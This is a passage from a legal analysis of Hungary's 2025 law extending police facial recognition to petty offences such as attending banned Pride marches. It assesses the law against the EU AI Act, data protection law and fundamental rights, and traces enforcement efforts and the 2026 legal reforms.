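They first argued that Hungary's information law treats petty offence proceedings as criminal. The definition they quote includes petty offences in data processing "for law enforcement purposes", but lists them separately from criminal offences. That supports the view that Hungary regards the work as law enforcement, but if anything it suggests that Hungary does not regard the offences as criminal. TASZ and its partners also assured marchers in the *Q&A* that a fine would be for "a petty offence, not a crime". However, they were explaining the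 effect on visas and criminal records, and EU law can use a wider concept of crime.

The groups have better support in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In case C-439/19, as they describe it, the court assessed whether an offence is criminal by its classification in national law, its nature and the nature of the penalty. They think Hungary's offence meets all three criteria. The classification counts against them, but the other two criteria favour them because the fine is meant to punish people for breaking a prohibition. They add that the European Court of Human Rights has treated minor offences connected with assemblies as criminal. A government can reply that the maximum fine is only €500 and that nobody can be confined for not paying. Still, the groups probably have the stronger case, because if national classification were decisive, any state could escape the ban by renaming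 its offences.

The two groups' argument about organisers adds less to their case. Organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison, and the groups point out that the same search could identify both organisers and ordinary marchers. But police usually know who the organiser is, because organisers have to notify them of the assembly, so an officer who submits a picture of an unknown marcher is normally looking for a petty offender.

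Finally, the groups called it absurd to protect people less when the offence is less serious. It would be strange if police had to meet strict conditions to look for a murderer in a crowd but none to look for a jaywalker, although data protection law would prevent that. The guidelines explain that "law enforcement" has the same meaning in the AI Act as in the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police. If petty offences fall outside that meaning, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies instead, and it also restricts the use of biometric data.

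This is also a problem for some of Hungary's critics. Benifei said that the plan would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR. A Commission spokesperson said in Context's *Will Hungary use facial recognition at Pride and is it legal?* (2025) that identification during or after Pride would be illegal under the GDPR, and that live identification would also breach the AI Act. But the AI Act's ban largely applies where the directive, rather than the GDPR, governs, so a search to punish a petty offence would not normally fall under both the ban and the GDPR. The critics can argue that the search is unlawful whether the GDPR or the directive governs it, but they need a different argument for each.

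The claim that no exception applies is easy to defend. A marcher is not a missing person or a suspect in a listed crime, and even the organiser's offence carries a maximum of one year in prison, below the four years the Act requires. Police can also open proceedings and search the register without a judge's approval, whereas the Act requires independent authorisation for real-time use. In heise online's *Pride parades*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, rejects the idea that Hungary could justify the searches by calling a march a terrorist threat. She is right about the terrorism exception, which requires a genuine threat.

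### A ban on a use and a law that permits it

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits police from using a system in a certain way, and the guidelines confirm that it does not forbid selling such a system or putting it into service. The four groups nevertheless concluded that the Hungarian law itself, and any use of the system under it, would be "manifestly non-compliant". That conclusion is too broad, because the next-day search takes place under the same law but falls outside the ban.

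The objection limits their conclusion but does not make the ten-minute search lawful. An EU regulation takes precedence over national law, so Hungarian police could not rely on Section 12/A to defend that search. Hungary also could not present Section 12/A as the national law that the Act requires for real-time use, since such a law must set out the permitted purposes and the authorisation procedure. The text of Hungary's legislation leaves police free to do something that EU law forbids, but to prove a breach of Article 5(1)(h), someone would have to show when police ran a search.

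### The argument from fundamental rights

The companion analysis avoids this difficulty by relying on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The authors cite rulings of the Court of Justice that a law can interfere with privacy just by providing a legal basis for processing personal data. They can therefore challenge the Hungarian law without knowing what police did at a particular march, and the difference between ten minutes and a day is no longer decisive. One of the four authors is Ádám Remport of TASZ, who in 2020 had asked mainly for safeguards.

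Their main precedent on facial recognition is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia*. By their account, the court found that using highly intrusive facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters, or to enforce the law on misdemeanours, violates the right to private life. The court considered safeguards even more important when the technology is live, which implies that retrospective use needs them too. The judgment also matters for EU law because the Charter must be interpreted in harmony with the European Convention on Human Rights.

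Hungary could try to distinguish the case by pointing out that its law provides for fines instead of arrests and that the expert procedure has real safeguards, including the rule that two experts must agree. But automatic comparison, the procedure that police would use against marchers, lacks those safeguards. EU law allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and processing it to impose a fine that can be as low as 6,500 forints seems unlikely to meet that test.

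The authors also argue that the ban on Pride violates freedom of expression and assembly and discriminates against LGBTQI people. They cite judgments against Poland and Russia for refusing to allow such marches. The Charter is a less certain basis for this part of the argument, because it binds member states only when they implement EU law. Police use of biometric data clearly falls under EU data protection law, but national rules on assemblies may not. The argument against the assembly ban is stronger under the Convention, which has no such limit.

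The government justifies the law as a way to protect children. According to the preamble to Act III, children's interests require the state to forbid people from holding banned assemblies, or from taking part in them despite a police warning. Hungary's constitution now ranks the child's right to protection and moral development above every other right except the right to life. When 17 EU governments criticised the measures, Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, replied that there was "no such thing in Hungary as a Pride ban".

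Defenders of the law could also argue that a fine is useless if police cannot find out who has to pay it. The law lets police search only when they suspect someone of an offence and do not know who it is. Marchers also receive a warning and can leave. Comparing a picture with an existing register may disturb people less than stopping each of them to ask for identification.

This defence would have merit if the underlying offence were legitimate, but the groups deny that it is. The companion analysis cites the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that suppressing LGBTQI expression is not reasonably connected to any legitimate objective, even child protection. An advocate general advising the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about Hungary's child protection law before that court ruled on it.

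In Context's article, two legal scholars at University College London who were not among the authors also doubted the government's position. Michael Veale thought child protection was unlikely to justify facial recognition under the Charter. Colm O'Cinneide saw a possible conflict with the Convention, because the ban is discriminatory and the authorities would use surveillance when there was no danger to public order.

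Child protection also cannot explain why Act III covers jaywalking. Réka Fülöp of the law firm KCG Partners, writing in CEE Legal Matters' *Facial Recognition and Minor Offences*, found that the explanatory memorandum merely states that authorities may now use biometric identification for minor offences and contains no assessment of the risks. She concluded only that the law "could be seen as inconsistent" with the aims of the AI Act, but she seriously doubted whether such an intrusive tool was necessary or proportionate for minor offences. Those doubts apply equally to a search during the march and one the following day.

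## Enforcement and Hungary's change of course

There is still no public ruling on whether Hungary's facial recognition law breaches Article 5(1)(h). In 2025 TASZ could not obtain the technical facts it needed to prove a breach, and the authorities announced they would not pursue the people who had marched in Budapest. In 2026 a new government rewrote the child protection rule behind the Pride ban, but reports of the vote do not mention the facial recognition clause.

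### Who can act against a police force

The AI Act leaves enforcement mostly to the member states. Each state must designate a market surveillance authority, which can investigate an AI system and order its user to stop using it. Hungary apparently gave this role to the minister responsible for enterprise development, in implementing legislation passed in 2025. A minister is badly placed to act against the police of the same government. For high-risk biometric systems that police use, the Act requires supervision by the data protection authority or an equally independent body, so a complaint about biometric surveillance of marchers belongs more naturally with the data protection authority.

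Fines are a weak threat against the Hungarian police. The Act caps fines for prohibited practices at €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher, but it lets each state decide how far fines apply to its own public bodies. Even if Hungarian law allowed a fine against the police, the money would only move from one part of the state budget to another, so an order to stop the searches would matter more.

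The ban also took effect before the system for enforcing it was in place. It has applied since 2 February 2025, but member states had until 2 August to designate their authorities, and the rules on fines took effect that day. Budapest Pride took place between those dates, on 28 June.

Courts could enforce the ban from the beginning. The Commission guidelines note that it has direct effect, so people can rely on it in a national court and ask for an injunction. A marcher fined after a live search could challenge the fine, and the Hungarian court could ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret Article 5(1)(h). But she would first have to find out how and when the police had identified her.

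The Commission cannot fine a police force under the Act, but it can bring infringement proceedings against Hungary. It first sends the government a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes the case to the Court of Justice. The court can then order interim measures, such as suspending a law until it rules. To win on Article 5(1)(h), the Commission would need evidence of a live search, or would have to persuade the court that a law permitting one is enough.

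### What TASZ asked and what it learned

Between March and July 2025, TASZ sent freedom of information requests to the forensic institute, the national police headquarters, district police departments, the Ministries of Energy and Interior, and the data protection authority. It wanted to know what the facial recognition system could do and how police would use it for petty offences. In their submission to the United Nations, Háttér Society, TASZ and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee report that several of these bodies declined to answer or denied that they controlled the data.

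TASZ did not learn the software's brand, type, accuracy, speed or capacity. When it asked how often the system led to a wrongful identification, police bodies replied that they did not collect such figures. The three organisations object that ministerial rules require statistics on all petty offence procedures. Those rules do not necessarily require the police to count mistakes, but the reply is worrying either way, because an officer has to choose among five similar faces and the police apparently could not tell how often officers choose the wrong one.

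The system's speed and capacity matter most for the AI Act. The campaigners' case under Article 5(1)(h) largely depends on police being able to identify people during a march, which is feasible if the software returns its five candidates in seconds but hardly possible if it takes hours. A government could argue that suspects would exploit detailed knowledge of the system's weaknesses. That may justify secrecy about how the software fails, but hardly about its brand or overall accuracy.

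TASZ also asked how police would manage if the system identified thousands of demonstrators at once. They cited the Petty Offence Act, under which related cases "may be merged". It remained unclear which police unit would handle the cases if a march crossed several districts.

In July 2025 TASZ complained to the data protection authority, which was also one of the bodies it had asked for information. TASZ argued that the refusals violated the right of access to public information and people's right to control their personal data. The submission of 7 November describes the complaint but no decision on it.

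The AI Act's duty to report each real-time use does not fill this gap, because a police force that considers its searches retrospective has no reason to report them.

### Budapest and Pécs

Police did not apply the new assembly ban consistently. They accepted four demonstrations planned for the International Day Against Homophobia, and on 17 May 2025 they protected a small rainbow march. On 26 May they banned a larger march because it resembled Pride, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, quashed this decision on 31 May, too late for the organisers to hold the event responsibly. When they chose a new date, police issued another ban, which the Kúria eventually upheld.

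Police also banned Budapest Pride, but the city went ahead with it as a municipal cultural event. Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026) reports that the organisers estimated the crowd at 350,000 to 400,000. Police opened an investigation into the mayor, Gergely Karácsony, but the authorities announced that they would not bring petty offence proceedings against participants. They had practical reasons not to, since officers would have needed thousands of hours to review the matches for such a crowd, and the city's claim that the march was a municipal event would have given each marcher a defence.

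Pécs Pride is the only annual LGBTQI-themed assembly outside the capital. Police banned it, and the Kúria approved the ban on 14 September 2025. The organiser held the march anyway, as an ordinary assembly. Police questioned him as a criminal suspect, and by early November they had recommended that prosecutors charge him. The submission to the UN concludes that organisers now depend on a political ally who can shield their event. The comparison with Budapest supports this only in part. Prosecutors later charged the mayor of Budapest too, but the city's involvement made the people who marched behind him much safer.

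There is no clear evidence that police used facial recognition at either march. The submission says that police film continuously at almost all assemblies and that the images "are also legally used" to identify participants. It gives both marches as examples of peaceful events. This passage seems to describe what the law permits, because it does not mention a specific search, a date or a person whom police identified this way.

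A mass search in Budapest is unlikely, because the law lets police request one only after they have opened proceedings, and the authorities had announced that they would open none against participants. Police could still have run searches for the criminal investigation or during identity checks. In Pécs they did not need the software to find the organiser, who was publicly known. This does not prove that police left the system unused, and the refusal to answer TASZ's questions makes it hard for anyone outside the government to check.

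The size of the Budapest crowd is also relevant to the claim that surveillance discourages protest. The threat of identification may have kept some people away, but many more came, perhaps because the ban had turned Pride into a protest against the government. Nobody knows who stayed at home, though, and being in such a large crowd made each person harder to identify. The threat may well deter more people in a smaller city, where police could realistically identify everyone who marches.

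### The appeals to the Commission

Rather than wait for a marcher to sue, the campaigners called on the Commission to open infringement proceedings and seek interim measures. A joint petition demanded a total ban on this kind of surveillance. In a European Parliament debate on 2 April 2025, a speaker had already warned that the restriction on assemblies was "not the only matter of serious concern", since the law also extended facial recognition to all administrative offences (European Parliament, 2025).

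Interim measures were the only EU remedy fast enough to affect a march in June. The Commission could have requested them in its pending Court of Justice case against the 2021 child protection law. However, that case did not concern facial recognition, so the judges might have refused to suspend the new clause. A separate case would have had to start from the beginning.

The Commission's only known responses were public statements, including its spokespeople's view that live identification at Pride would breach the AI Act. There is no sign that it opened proceedings over the facial recognition law. Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*, lists the main legal disputes between Hungary and the EU from January to mid-August 2026 and includes none over this law. TASZ and its partners also mention no such proceedings in the repeal proposals they published that June, although proceedings would have helped their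 case.

The Commission's caution is understandable, because nobody had shown that police had run a live search, and a judgment against the child protection law would remove the basis of the Pride ban. But the Commission could have challenged Hungary's biometric surveillance law on data protection grounds without evidence of a live search. Waiting for the child protection case also left the rest of the clause, including searches for jaywalkers, unchallenged.

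### The EU judgment and the change of government

The Court of Justice decided the child protection case, C-769/22, on 21 April 2026. According to Wahl, it found that the 2021 law violated EU rules on services, the GDPR and the Charter's guarantees of dignity, non-discrimination and free expression. The court called the contested provisions "a coordinated series of discriminatory measures". It also found for the first time that a state had breached Article 2 of the EU Treaty, which sets out the Union's founding values, but it limited such findings to "manifest and particularly serious" breaches.

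The judgment removed the government's main justification for identifying Pride marchers. If a state may not treat the depiction of homosexuality as a danger to children, it can hardly scan people's faces to punish them for it. But the court did not rule on Act III or on facial recognition, so it left open whether police may use the technology for other petty offences. The judgment also came almost five years after the Hungarian parliament passed the law it ruled on, which is far too slow to protect a particular demonstration.

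By then Viktor Orbán had lost power. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in the election of 12 April, enough to change the constitution, and Magyar became prime minister on 9 May. Prosecutors had charged Karácsony in January and the Pécs organiser in February, but they dropped both cases on 4 June. Human rights organisations welcomed the decision, but it meant that no court would have to decide in those trials whether the assembly ban was compatible with EU law.

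Magyar did not at first treat repeal as urgent. In RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), published on 9 June, he said the 2025 march could have taken place under the existing rules because police could have decided not to ban it. He also said his government was ready to amend the law if professional or civil organisations thought it necessary.

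His reading of the law is doubtful. Police do have to judge whether an assembly is likely to breach the child protection rule. But according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), the Kúria had held that any assembly where homosexuality or transgender identity appears in any form is unlawful. Police could therefore hardly accept a Pride march before the Court of Justice ruled.

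In 2026 police accepted Budapest Pride without restrictions. Szabolcs Hegyi, a legal expert at TASZ, told Népszava he suspected that Orbán had ordered the 2025 ban and that the change of government explained the different decision. The April judgment is another possible explanation, since EU law takes precedence and police could no longer properly rely on the child protection rule. In either case, Hegyi is right that the law police had used to ban the 2025 march was still in force when the 2026 march set off on 27 June, and that a later government could have told police to use it again.

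### The June proposals

Six organisations answered Magyar's invitation on 18 June. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) names them as Amnesty International Hungary, Diverse Youth Network, Háttér Society, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, TASZ and the Rainbow Mission Foundation, which organises Budapest Pride. They sent their proposals to the prime minister, two other ministers and the members of three parliamentary committees.

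They asked parliament to repeal the assembly ban, the special offence of attending an assembly banned under it, and the harsher rules on collecting fines. In October 2025, an opposition MP had submitted a bill to repeal all of Act III, but the provisions were still in force eight months later.

The organisations proposed that Parliament immediately restrict automatic facial recognition comparison to, at most, the cases the law allowed before Act III, namely crimes and petty offences punishable by confinement. After a public consultation, Parliament should then decide for which offences the technology is necessary and proportionate, taking EU law into account. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee notes that Hungary held no such consultation even when it first introduced facial recognition.

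The proposal is much narrower than the total ban in the petition. It would still allow police, at least for now, to search the national register for suspected criminals and some petty offenders, and it leaves open what the consultation should decide. It is closer to the precise legal framework TASZ wanted in 2021 than to the campaign's demands in Brussels. An organisation can consistently support a total ban and also ask a new government for a change it might make within weeks.

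The first step would protect most marchers, since attending a banned assembly is punishable only by a fine, but it would not bring Hungarian law fully into line with Article 5(1)(h). Police could still film someone suspected of a minor crime and search for them ten minutes later without a judge's approval, which the Act most likely forbids. The organisations' reference to EU law suggests that they expected to deal with this later, but they could easily have added an explicit ban on live searches.

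### The October amendment

On 13 October 2026, parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBTQI provisions from the 2021 law. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) calls this the first significant reversal of Orbán's restrictions on LGBTQI people. The new wording no longer singles out homosexuality or gender identity. It protects minors from material that can seriously harm their "physical, intellectual, emotional or moral development".

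Orbán's Fidesz party accused the government of "neutering" the law under EU pressure. Hungary did face such pressure, since it was trying to unlock billions of euros in EU funds that depended on reforms, and Magyar said the changes would align Hungary with EU rules. But the April judgment obliged any Hungarian government to change the law, regardless of the funds. Benics (2026) reports in *Elfogadták az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* that Fidesz, its Christian Democratic ally KDNP and the far-right Mi Hazánk party all voted against. Magyar replied that they had rejected measures to protect children from violence and to help babies left in hospitals.

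The official reasoning that Benics summarises concerns pornography, sexual exploitation, abuse and grooming, while Euronews' *Elfogadta a parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026) also reports limits on advertising in public spaces. Neither report mentions the assembly ban or facial recognition, nor does Hürriyet Daily News. News reports often omit technical clauses, so parliament may have repealed these measures, but this remains unconfirmed.

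Reactions to the reform do not settle the matter. A month before the vote, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) called the reform an important step but said more work remained. Thorpe's *The Hungarian parliament scraps Orbán's anti-LGBTQ measures* (2026) reported that activists welcomed the vote but asked for changes to other Orbán-era laws. They may have meant the assembly ban, but they could also have meant Hungary's refusal since 2020 to legally recognise transgender people's gender.

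Even if the assembly ban remains law, it has probably lost most of its force. It relies on the child protection act to define unlawful content. If parliament deleted that act's passage on homosexuality and gender, police could ban a Pride march only by arguing that it seriously impairs children's development. A hostile government might try this because "moral development" is vague, but it would be defying a judgment of the Court of Justice.

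The facial recognition clause does not depend on the child protection act in this way, so a new definition of harmful content does not narrow it. Unless parliament has also amended the facial recognition law, police can still search the register for a jaywalker or for people at a demonstration banned for some other reason. Attending any banned assembly was a petty offence before Act III and would remain one after its repeal. Tisza has had enough votes since May to change this.
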